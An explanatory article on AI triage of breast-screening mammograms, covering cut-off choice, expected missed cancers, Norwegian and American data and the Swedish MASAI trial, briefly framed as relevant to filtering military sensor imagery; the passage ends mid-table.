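# AI triage of medical images and what it implies for machine-filtered review of military sensor data

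## How a machine can decide which images people read

AI triage of medical images uses software to sort images so that some get more or earlier human attention and others get less or none. The software is usually a neural network trained on past images with known diagnoses. It gives each exam (the set of images from one person's visit) a risk score, a number for how suspicious the exam looks. A hospital or screening programme picks a cut-off, and exams that score below it form a low-risk group that gets less attention. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists read very large numbers of mostly normal images under a fixed protocol and cancer registries later show which cleared women had cancer.

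Armed forces have a problem that looks similar. Drones, satellites and other sensors collect more imagery and video than analysts can watch, so a classifier (software that sorts each image or stretch of video into a category) selects what they see. Anyone who approves such a system needs to know how often it will hide something important and whether anyone would find out. Medical researchers have measured both for mammograms, but it is much less clear how far those measurements hold for military sensor data.

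### The path from mammogram to diagnosis

BreastScreen Norway, the country's national programme, follows the usual European arrangement. It invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years for a mammogram, an X-ray of each breast from two angles. Two radiologists read each exam independently, which is called double reading, and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both readers give only 1s, the exam is negative. If either gives a 2 or higher, the two discuss the exam at a consensus meeting and bring in a third reader if they cannot agree. They either dismiss the exam, which then counts as negative, or recall the woman for more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine.

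*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 Norwegian women screened this way. Per 10,000 women, both readers scored 8,973 exams as normal, and the other 1,027 went to consensus. In about 735 of those 1,027 exams, only one of the two readers had seen anything suspicious. At the consensus meeting, 621 exams were dismissed and 406 women were recalled, of whom 62 had cancer.

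That disagreement is the case for having a second reader. Of the 62 cancers, 14 had a normal score from one of the two radiologists. With only one of the two reading, picked at random, the programme would have missed about half of those, or 7 cancers in 10,000 women. The cancers that only one reader flagged had a median diameter of 11 mm, against 14 mm for those both flagged, and a quarter were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), against 16%. Some of these lesions would have done little harm, which arguably makes the loss less serious, but screening is also meant to find small tumours.

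Even with double reading, another 19 women in 10,000 had an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening exam and before the next one was due. (The Norwegian count also includes a few that were found more than six months after a recall had found nothing.) Some of these tumours grew after the exam, but Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew the diagnosis could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier images. In four out of five women with interval cancer, both readers had scored the exam as normal. In one out of eight, at least one reader had flagged the exam and the consensus meeting dismissed it, though the study counted by woman, so the reader may have flagged a different spot from the later tumour. Any software that takes over part of the reading should be judged against this record.

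### Why programmes want fewer reads

Norwegian radiologists make two reads per exam, or 20,000 reads to find those 62 cancers. Radiologists are also scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32% and forecasts 40% by 2030. Screening is a tempting place to save radiologists' time because nearly every exam is normal.

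The saving in radiologists' time is modest, though. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates it for breast screening in Norway, where the median read took 25 seconds and the mean 41. Allowing a full minute per read, all the country's screen reading took 6.5 person-years in 2024, about 9% of the radiologists' work at the breast centres. Giving one of the two reads to software would free 3.3 person-years, or 4.5%. But each recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so the saving would disappear if using software as the second reader raised the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.8%. In Britain, three-quarters of radiology departments in the Royal College of Radiologists census use AI, and only one in five report that it has reduced their workload so far, although those tools do many jobs besides triage.

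Guideline writers disagree about how much weight to give the shortage of specialists. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest double reading over single reading. They also suggest adding AI support to the two readers, but advise against replacing two readers with one reader plus AI. Both AI recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence that the guideline panel rates as very low certainty. New Italian guidelines go further, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening* (2026). They suggest letting AI select which exams get two readers and which get one, and the screening group that announced them cited the chronic shortage of specialists. They still advise against simply replacing the second reader with AI. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations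 fall somewhere in between. In them, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), writing in *ESR Essentials*, judge that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, but that nobody yet knows the best way to do it and that data on long-term outcomes are lacking.

### Measuring what screening finds and misses

Arguments about triage turn on six quantities. The table works them out for 10,000 women at the Norwegian rates, with two years of follow-up.

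| Measure | Meaning | Among 10,000 women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | Share of women who have cancer, whether found at screening or in the two years after | 81 (0.8%) |
| Recall | Women invited back for further tests | 406 (4.1%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of the cancers that screening detected | 62 of 81 (77%) |
| Interval cancer | Cancers that came to light between screenings | 19 (0.2%) |
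| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly left alone | 9,576 of 9,919 (96.5%) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of women not recalled who were truly free of cancer | 9,576 of 9,594 (99.8%) |

Negative predictive value can mislead when prevalence is low. Suppose a programme tossed a coin for each of the 10,000 women and left half the exams unread. About 40 cancers would be among the unread exams, yet the negative predictive value would still be 99.2%. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a figure above 99% without also knowing the prevalence or, better, the number of cancers in the low-risk group.

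Sensitivity has a different weakness. It depends on how long patients are followed, so two figures are comparable only if their follow-up is comparable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a test of Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, gives the first human reader a sensitivity of only 44%. The Norwegian programme's figure is 77%, but the gap overstates any difference in skill, because the British figure is for one reader working alone and counts as misses many cancers that surfaced late in 39 months of follow-up. Among Norwegian women who came back two years later, the next screening found another 51 cancers per 10,000. Counting all of those as misses would cut the programme's sensitivity to about 47%, with no change in how the radiologists read. Some of those tumours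 were visible at the first screening and others did not yet exist, and no follow-up period separates the two cleanly.

### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to about 2010

Radiologists used software on mammograms long before any of it routed exams. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. These programs marked suspicious spots on the image, and American radiologists still read every exam and judged the marks themselves. The programs made close to 2,000 false marks for each one that lay on a cancer. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the technology in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

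A large English trial gave encouraging results. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, enrolled 31,057 women at three centres and had most of the films read both by two readers and by a single reader with the software. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers. Single reading with the software found 198, with a slightly higher recall rate of 3.9% against 3.4% for double reading.

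The software did worse in routine use in the United States. At seven facilities that introduced it between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 exams barely changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after). A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a similar but milder pattern, with recalls rising from 8.4% to 8.9% and no change in sensitivity. On digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams both with and without the software. Among the 107 radiologists in that group who read exams with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%). This is a subgroup in observational data, and radiologists may have used the software on the harder exams. Still, a reading experiment suggests a plausible way the software could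 lower sensitivity, since radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal when the software had not marked them.

The English and American results are hard to reconcile. In England, one reader with software matched two readers, so the software seems to have roughly replaced the second reader, but in ordinary American practice it had no detectable benefit. Part of the gap may come from the setting, since American radiologists were already recalling more than twice as many women as English radiologists were. Both results also come from older software, and the accuracy of a program from 2002 is no guide to that of current neural networks, which learn the appearance of cancer from large numbers of images. But how a radiologist reacts to a mark, or to the lack of one, may have changed less.

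### Four ways to route an exam

Newer software can also change who looks at an exam and when. It can do this in four ways, each of which can lead to a different mistake.

| What the software does | What a person still sees | Error that becomes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorders the queue | Every exam, with the usual number of readers, in a new order | An urgent case without a flag waits longer than it would have in order of arrival |
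| Cuts two readers to one | Every exam, but some of them only once | The only reader misses a cancer that the absent reader would have caught |
| Removes the human reader | Only the exams that the software does not settle | A cancer goes unseen by anyone until symptoms or the next screening |
| Raises an alert after a human has called the exam normal | Every exam, and the flagged ones again | False alerts cause needless recalls, or readers relax because they expect an alert |

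Reordering matters mostly in hospitals, where a scan may show a bleed that needs treatment within the hour, whereas a screening mammogram can wait a few days.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies and about a million exams, classifies the other arrangements. One way to cut two readers to one is to have the software replace the second radiologist on every exam, usually with a human settling any disagreement. Without that step, if patients are recalled whenever either the software or the radiologist finds something, false alarms increase quickly. In a simulation on German exams, the recall rate rose from 13% to 25%, although the simulation left out the consensus meeting that would have dismissed some of the false alarms. Another way is to use the software's risk score only to decide whether one radiologist or two will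 read the exam. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this version.

Software can clear the lowest-scoring exams and leave the rest for people to read. In a stronger form of automation, it also recalls the highest-scoring women without asking a radiologist, so its mistakes at both ends of the scale can go unreviewed. Across the studies that tried to clear exams automatically, the share that no human would read ranged from 20% to 70%.

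*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the main example of the alert, the German PRAIM study, which covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software labelled exams as normal when it was confident, gave no verdict when it was unsure, and had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they had passed an exam it rated as highly suspicious. The alert by itself only prompts a second look, but the "normal" label can change how carefully radiologists read an exam that is still formally theirs to judge.

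Mixtures like this are common. In MASAI, for instance, readers also saw marks on the higher-scoring exams, much as they did with the older software, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks. Only two of the 13 studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues were prospective or randomised. Most of the others ran software over old exams that people had already read. Such simulations can count the reads a programme would save, but they cannot show how radiologists would read if they knew a machine had sorted their work.

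Any arrangement that acts on a risk score also needs someone to choose the cut-off at which an exam is handled differently. Most studies in the review used the vendor's default or a value set beforehand on other data. One study set its cut-off afterwards, using the same exams on which it reported its results, which tends to overstate the software's performance.

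## Choosing the cut-off and counting the cancers below it

A programme can choose a cut-off by running the software over past exams for which a cancer registry shows who had cancer. It tries different cut-offs on the risk score and, for each one, counts how many exams would have had one fewer reader and how many of those contained cancer. A higher cut-off saves more reads but puts more cancers into the low-risk group, so somebody has to decide how many missed cancers the saving is worth.

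One way to avoid that decision is to fix the size of the low-risk group instead. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes how Transpara, a commercial product, grades exams from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of exams in each grade. Grades 1 to 7 count as low risk, so that group should hold about 70% of exams, but the share can vary between populations. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), it was 58.2% for ordinary two-dimensional mammograms and 68.1% for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*.

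Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, chose the cut-off using stored exams from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital network. The lowest-scoring cancer was at the 34.86th percentile of scores, and they set the cut-off one percentile lower as a safety margin. This choice guaranteed 100% sensitivity on those exams. Without a margin, the chance that the next cancer from the same population scores below all *n* stored ones is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 1% with 100 stored cancers. The network then used the software on 40,603 new exams, with radiologists still reading every one. The radiologists recalled 1,090 women whose exams the software had rated low-risk in both breasts, and 4 of them had cancer. Park and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 0.37%, which is 4 divided by the 1,090 recalls. It does not measure the share of cancers that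 fell below the cut-off.

It is safer to choose the cut-off on one set of exams and test it on another. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRUST* with 5,997 exams from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of which contained cancer. They chose a cut-off on a fifth of the exams, aiming to keep 98% of the cancers above it, and applied it once to the rest. On these test exams, their baseline model fell short of the 98% target and also of a 95% target. The 98% failure is not surprising, because the fifth used for choosing held only 30 cancers, so keeping 98% of them meant keeping all 30. By the 1/(*n* + 1) rule, about 1 in 31 new cancers would then score below all 30. That is nearly 4 of the 119 cancers in the test exams, and the target allowed only 2.

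A second model, trained with the cut-off in mind, did meet the target. It cleared 19.7% of the test exams, or about 950, and the published figures imply that one of them contained cancer. But Shafie and colleagues could only say with 99% confidence that the cancer rate among cleared exams was below 0.70%. That bound shows the filter worked on these exams, because cancer was unusually common in them (2.5%). In an ordinary screening population, where about 0.8% of women have cancer, the same bound would be barely below the rate with no filter.

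### Expected misses

The number of cancers that a filter will put into the low-risk group is easy to estimate:

**expected misses = exams × prevalence × (1 − the filter's sensitivity)**

The filter's sensitivity is the share of cancers that score above the cut-off. If 10,000 women come for screening, 0.8% of them have cancer, and the filter's sensitivity is 90%, then 10,000 × 0.008 × 0.1 = 8 cancers score below the cut-off and fall in the low-risk group.

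Prevalence and sensitivity must refer to the same set of cancers, and published studies differ on which ones they count. In the studies covered by *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, prevalence was 0.64–0.71% where researchers counted only cancers found at screening and 0.71–1.22% where they added interval cancers. Software nearly always looks more sensitive when researchers count only screen-detected cancers, because that count leaves out the cancers that people found hardest to see. A buyer who applies the sensitivity from such a study to all cancers will expect far too few misses.

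### A million Norwegian exams

The largest set of numbers for the formula comes from Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. They ran a commercial product, Vara, on exams that BreastScreen Norway carried out between 2004 and 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers at screening, and another 1,812 women had interval cancers. The first four columns below show what fell under four possible cut-offs, and the last two are calculated from those counts.

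| Exams called negative | Screen-detected cancers below | Interval cancers below | Share of all known cancers | Negative predictive value | Extra exams cleared per extra screen-detected cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 50% | 21 | 342 | 4.7% | 99.93% | 24,200 |
| Lowest 70% | 107 | 625 | 9.4% | 99.90% | 2,400 |
| Lowest 80% | 200 | 838 | 13.3% | 99.87% | 1,100 |
| Lowest 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 19.8% | 99.83% | 460 |

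When the lowest-scoring 70% of exams are called negative, 732 cancers fall below the cut-off, or about 1 per 1,000 cleared exams. The negative predictive value is 99.9%, even though those 732 are 9.4% of all known cancers. Clearing exams at random would give 99.2%, so even a perfect filter could improve on chance by only 0.8 of a percentage point. Raising the cut-off from the lowest 50% to the lowest 90% increases the number of screen-detected cancers below it twentyfold but lowers the negative predictive value by only a tenth of a percentage point.

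The last column is more useful for choosing a cut-off. The first half of the exams to be cleared contains only one screen-detected cancer per 24,200 exams. Raising the share cleared from 80% to 90% adds one cancer for every 460 extra exams.

Of the 732 cancers below the 70% cut-off, screening had detected 107 and missed 625 interval cancers, even though two radiologists had read every exam. If nobody had read the low-risk group, the women with interval cancers would have been no worse off. The other 107 women would not have been diagnosed until they developed symptoms or attended their next screening two years later. That is about 1 woman in 9,500 screened, and Hovda and colleagues estimate that it would have lowered the programme's sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%.

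The interval cancers are still somewhat relevant because some were visible on the old images, and a programme that stops reading an exam gives up the chance that a better reader would have found one.

Both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 a score of 3 or higher, meaning at least intermediate suspicion, and Hovda and colleagues think the software should most likely have scored these higher. The software's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exam with cancer scores higher than one without, ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 across the ten breast centres. With a single national cut-off, the software would probably miss a larger share of cancers at the centres where its AUROC was lower.

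AUROC is a poor guide to the cut-off because it averages over the whole range of scores, while a filter depends on the low end. Shafie and colleagues compared five models on a second set of exams, from the United States and Australia. The model with the lowest AUROC cleared the most exams at the 98% target (14.3%, against 7.0–9.9% for the others).

### Keeping one reader for the low-risk group

The loss is smaller if one radiologist still reads the low-risk exams, as in a Danish programme. The formula needs one more factor, the share of these cancers that a lone reader misses. Of the 107 cancers, at least 40 had a normal score from one of the two radiologists, and at least 12 had a normal score from neither. A single reader picked at random would therefore have missed between 20 and 48 of them, if the consensus meetings had gone the same way.

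This is more than radiologists' average performance would suggest. Across all screen-detected cancers in Norway, a single reader misses about 11%, which would be 12 of the 107. The actual share was higher, between 19% and 44%, because cancers that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for people. Multiplying the software's miss rate by the average reader's, as if the two were independent, will therefore underestimate the loss.

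On the stored exams, leaving a smaller group entirely unread looks at least as good as keeping one reader for a larger group. Reading the lowest 70% once instead of twice would have saved about 712,000 reads and missed 20 to 48 more cancers. Removing both readers from the lowest 50% would have saved about 1,017,000 reads and missed 21 more. The argument for keeping a reader rests more on failures that the stored exams may not include, such as wrong scores on images from a new X-ray machine. A person still looking at the images has some chance of noticing such failures.

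### Setting losses against gains

Triage could also help radiologists find cancers they now miss, since they would read fewer exams, a larger share of which would contain cancer. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, calculated this possible gain and the losses together. They applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to 114,229 stored exams from one American centre. Of these, 864 (0.76%) were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. Radiologists had recalled 716 of those women and missed 148.

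The framework starts with the gross misses, which are all the cancers below the cut-off. Subtracting those that radiologists had also missed gives the net misses. The last step subtracts the extra cancers that radiologists might find among the exams they still read. Nobody knows how many that would be, so Bernstein and colleagues tried 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the cancers above the cut-off that radiologists had missed. The table shows their two main cut-offs under the 30% assumption.

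| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exams nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Gross misses | 49 | 223 |
| Net misses | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers above the cut-off that radiologists had missed | 129 | 66 |
| Additional misses if radiologists now find 30% of those | None (a gain of about 9) | 121 |
| Women without cancer spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The 0.20 cut-off maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a standard rule known as Youden's J. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal. But these exams included 131 women without cancer for every woman with it, so the rule will put one more cancer in the low-risk group whenever that clears at least 131 more healthy exams, a trade-off few screening programmes would knowingly accept.

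Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.05 because it is the highest cut-off at which, under the 30% assumption, triage would add no missed cancers overall. The result depends heavily on that assumption. To break even at 0.05, radiologists would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they had missed, or 23%. At 0.20 they could not break even, since finding all 66 would still leave the programme 75 cancers worse off. Bernstein and colleagues suggest measuring the real percentage in an experiment in which radiologists read the same exams with and without triage. Even a cut-off that breaks even would harm some women and help others, which the total does not show.

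Bernstein and colleagues offer their numbers only as an illustration, but they show how much the result depends on the software. At the Mirai cut-off that clears 70% of exams, 125 of the 716 cancers found by radiologists (17%) fall below it. In Norway, 1.8% of cancers fell below a Vara cut-off that cleared the same share of exams. The task may explain part of the gap, because Mirai estimates risk from two-dimensional images alone, while radiologists at the American centre also had tomosynthesis for some exams.

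### Low-scoring cancers at UCLA

The UCLA researchers, led by Iris Chen, tested Transpara on 26,693 two-dimensional mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis exams. Radiologists had read them without the software, and a state cancer registry showed which patients were diagnosed with cancer within a year. When only grades 1 to 7 counted as negative, the software's sensitivity on two-dimensional mammograms was 94.0%, so 6% of the cancers were in the low-risk group. On tomosynthesis, about 11% of the cancers were in that group. The radiologists' sensitivity was 88.6% on two-dimensional mammograms and 83.8% on tomosynthesis.

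The researchers also tried a higher cut-off, counting everything below grade 10 as negative. On two-dimensional mammograms, the share of all cancers that fell in the low-risk group rose from 6% to about 26%, and the negative predictive value fell from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Press reports of the study stressed how many healthy women the software would recall, which was 41.8% of all women at the lower cut-off, compared with 7.2% for the radiologists. This is a serious objection to letting the software recall women by itself, but it matters much less for triage, where a radiologist reads the exams above the cut-off and the 41.8% is the workload that remains.

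The cancers the software missed were mostly small and without microscopic spread to the lymph nodes, according to Hall (2025) in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. Chen and colleagues concluded that radiologists can probably trust a low-risk result without harming patients if women are screened every year. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools* describes similar findings from a Korean study of another product, made by the Seoul company Lunit. That product missed 154 of 1,097 cancers, and the missed cancers were more often 2 cm or smaller and of low grade.

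The Norwegian data are less comforting. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers below the 70% cut-off, 91 were invasive. Their median diameter was 10 mm, smaller than the 13 mm for invasive cancers among the highest-scoring 3% of exams, but 18% of them had reached the lymph nodes, close to the 21% in the high-scoring group. Norwegian women are also screened every two years, so the UCLA conclusion, which assumes annual screening, does not apply to them.

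### What stored exams cannot show

Small samples can make a filter look flawless. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation in which clearing the lowest-scoring 60% of exams missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The whole sample included 547 women with cancer. In Norway, clearing only the lowest-scoring 50% missed 21 of 5,977 cancers. At that rate, one would expect at most two misses in a sample as small as the Swedish one, and there could easily be none by chance.

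A larger archive solves that problem, but it cannot show how people will read images once software has sorted them. At NYU, a simulation on stored exams suggested that clearing the lowest-scoring 43.8% would prevent 31.7% of unnecessary recalls without missing a cancer. The simulation assumed that the radiologists' own decisions would stay the same. In live use, they still read every exam but saw a green label on each breast below the cut-off and a grey one on the rest. When both breasts were green, the recall rate fell from 7.6% to 5.7%. When neither was green, it rose from 14.3% to 16.9%, and the overall rate rose from 11.6% to 12.6%. Park and colleagues had defined grey to mean only that the software had nothing to contribute, but the radiologists may have taken it as a warning. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may also have changed.

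Agreement between triage studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sossavi and colleagues pooled the studies and found that triage detected 1.02 times as many cancers as the usual reading, with no measurable variation between studies. They explain that each study had set its cut-off to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. The studies therefore agree on cancer detection largely because their designers aimed for the same result.

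It is harder still to learn from an archive whether the exams that only the software flagged contained cancer. In Norway, 147 of the interval cancers were in the 1% of exams with the highest scores, and radiologists had not sent 96 of these to a consensus meeting. If the programme had also discussed that top 1% and found all 96, it would have made up for most of the 107 cancers lost below the 70% cut-off. But the researchers had only one score per exam, so they did not know whether a high score came from the tumour or from something harmless elsewhere in the breast.

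A smaller UCLA study, *External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025), did check the location for 13 cancers that radiologists had missed on two-dimensional mammograms. All 13 exams scored above the low-risk range, but the software marked the right spot in only 7. A radiologist may still dismiss a correct mark. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location*, a review of 270 Norwegian cases, concludes that most interval cancers showed subtle signs or none on the earlier images, and that readers would probably not have recalled the women. This may be one reason why estimates of the share of interval cancers that software could catch run from about 5% to 78%, the range given in UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*.

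Trials in live screening can follow up such flags. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, the software alone flagged 1,886 exams. Radiologists at the consensus meeting recalled 86 of the women, and 19 had cancer. Exams that only one radiologist had flagged led to 263 recalls and 9 cancers. In another live test, the GEMINI study, the software picked out 1,345 exams for an extra human review, and *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports 55 recalls and 11 cancers. Researchers could not have established these gains from an archive. But radiologists dismissed more than 95% of the exams that only the software had flagged, and it takes years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

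## Giving low-risk mammograms one reader instead of two

In tests on stored exams, removing the second reader from low-scoring mammograms causes few cancers to be missed. The best evidence on whether this holds in live screening comes from two programmes. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a randomised trial with nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. The Capital Region of Denmark introduced a similar arrangement for its whole screening programme in November 2021 and compared the results with those of the previous year.

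### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four Swedish sites, and all but 172 took part. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's exams to read, so the same 16 people read exams from both groups.

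In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assigned one radiologist to each exam in the AI group that Transpara scored 1 to 9, and two to each that scored 10. Only 7.2% of exams in the AI group scored 10, rather than the intended 10%, so about 92% had a single reader. The software produced no score for 0.7%, and those went to the usual two readers.

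Besides routing the exams, the software showed radiologists the score in their worklist and on the image monitor, because the designers wanted it to influence the reading. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but these marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of the reading. The software added an extra flag to roughly the top 1% of exams. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women with flagged exams unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

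In the control group, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that part of Sweden, whereas Norwegian radiologists read independently. A second reader who knows the first opinion may add less. If so, removing that reader would matter less in Sweden than in a programme with independent reading.

The trial also had a safety check after 80,000 women, because a single reader might miss many more cancers than two. The researchers could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the programme's usual 5. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, so they continued.

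### Fewer reads and more cancers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. The last three rows of the table come from the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
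| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads, including those at consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer reads in the AI group. Nobody measured the time saved, but it would come to about 970 hours at the 50 exams an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. The share of exams that went to a consensus meeting hardly changed (3.8% against 3.7%), although the researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more cases.

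Cancer detection rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 9% to 51%. This increase is too large to put down to chance, and there were only seven more false positives. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

It is less clear how many of the extra cancers needed finding. Screening can harm women by detecting tumours that would never have caused symptoms, since doctors will usually treat them anyway. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade (100 against 67), and the number of tumours over 2 cm was about the same (44 against 48). Detection rates alone are not enough to tell whether the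 women were better off, so the trial's primary outcome was the number of interval cancers, which tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin, which the researchers must fix in advance. The margin is needed because no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equally good. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two methods lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

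MASAI's non-inferiority margin was 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. The control group's rate was 1.76 per 1,000 women, so the margin would allow up to 2.11, or about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Lång and colleagues say they chose the margin by considering interval cancers together with the reading workload, so it reflects a judgement about how much harm is acceptable for the reduction in reading. A programme right at the margin that saved as many reads as MASAI did would have one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 reads saved. A finding of non-inferiority should not satisfy someone who thinks that is too many.

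Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed the non-inferiority test because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, including no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The researchers had planned to test for superiority as a secondary hypothesis, but this result does not show that AI-supported reading is better.

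Press reports often presented the ratio as a benefit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, which correctly describes 82 against 93. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) went further and attributed the 12% reduction to AI-assisted screening, although the difference may be due to chance. Reports of fewer aggressive interval cancers need the same caution. The biggest gap was in the subtypes with a poorer prognosis, 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. By the usual approximation, the confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.08, so it too includes 1, the value for no difference.

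AI-supported reading also passed by less than the headline result suggests. By the same approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. With equal numbers in the two groups, it would have failed by a wide margin. The confidence interval is wide because interval cancers are rare, with only about 90 per group. If the two methods were equally good, a trial with this many interval cancers would pass only about a quarter of the time, so a failure would have reflected the trial's size more than the software's performance.

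Confirming a true 12% reduction would take about 1,000 interval cancers in the control group, roughly eleven times as many as MASAI had. A much larger trial is starting in England and is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Gommers and colleagues found it across age groups and levels of breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if it prevents no interval cancers, which is why it could clearly improve when interval cancers did not clearly fall. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers detected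 at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the group without AI (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Screen-detected and interval cancers totalled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, and a difference of 65 is larger than expected by chance, so many women in the control group probably had an undetected cancer. Some of these cancers will be found at the next screening, and others might never cause trouble. The next round should help to show how many are of each kind, because if the AI-supported readers mostly found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in their group.

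### Routing or detection support?

Removing a reader does not by itself find any cancers, so the extra 76 must have come from something else in the package, such as the marks, the scores, the flag on the top 1%, or radiologists paying more attention because they had fewer exams to read. MASAI compared the whole package with double reading, so its results don't show how much each part contributed.

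Lång and colleagues broke down the cancers by score for the 39,996 women in the AI group at the safety check.

| Risk score | Exams | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers detected | Exams per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 14 |

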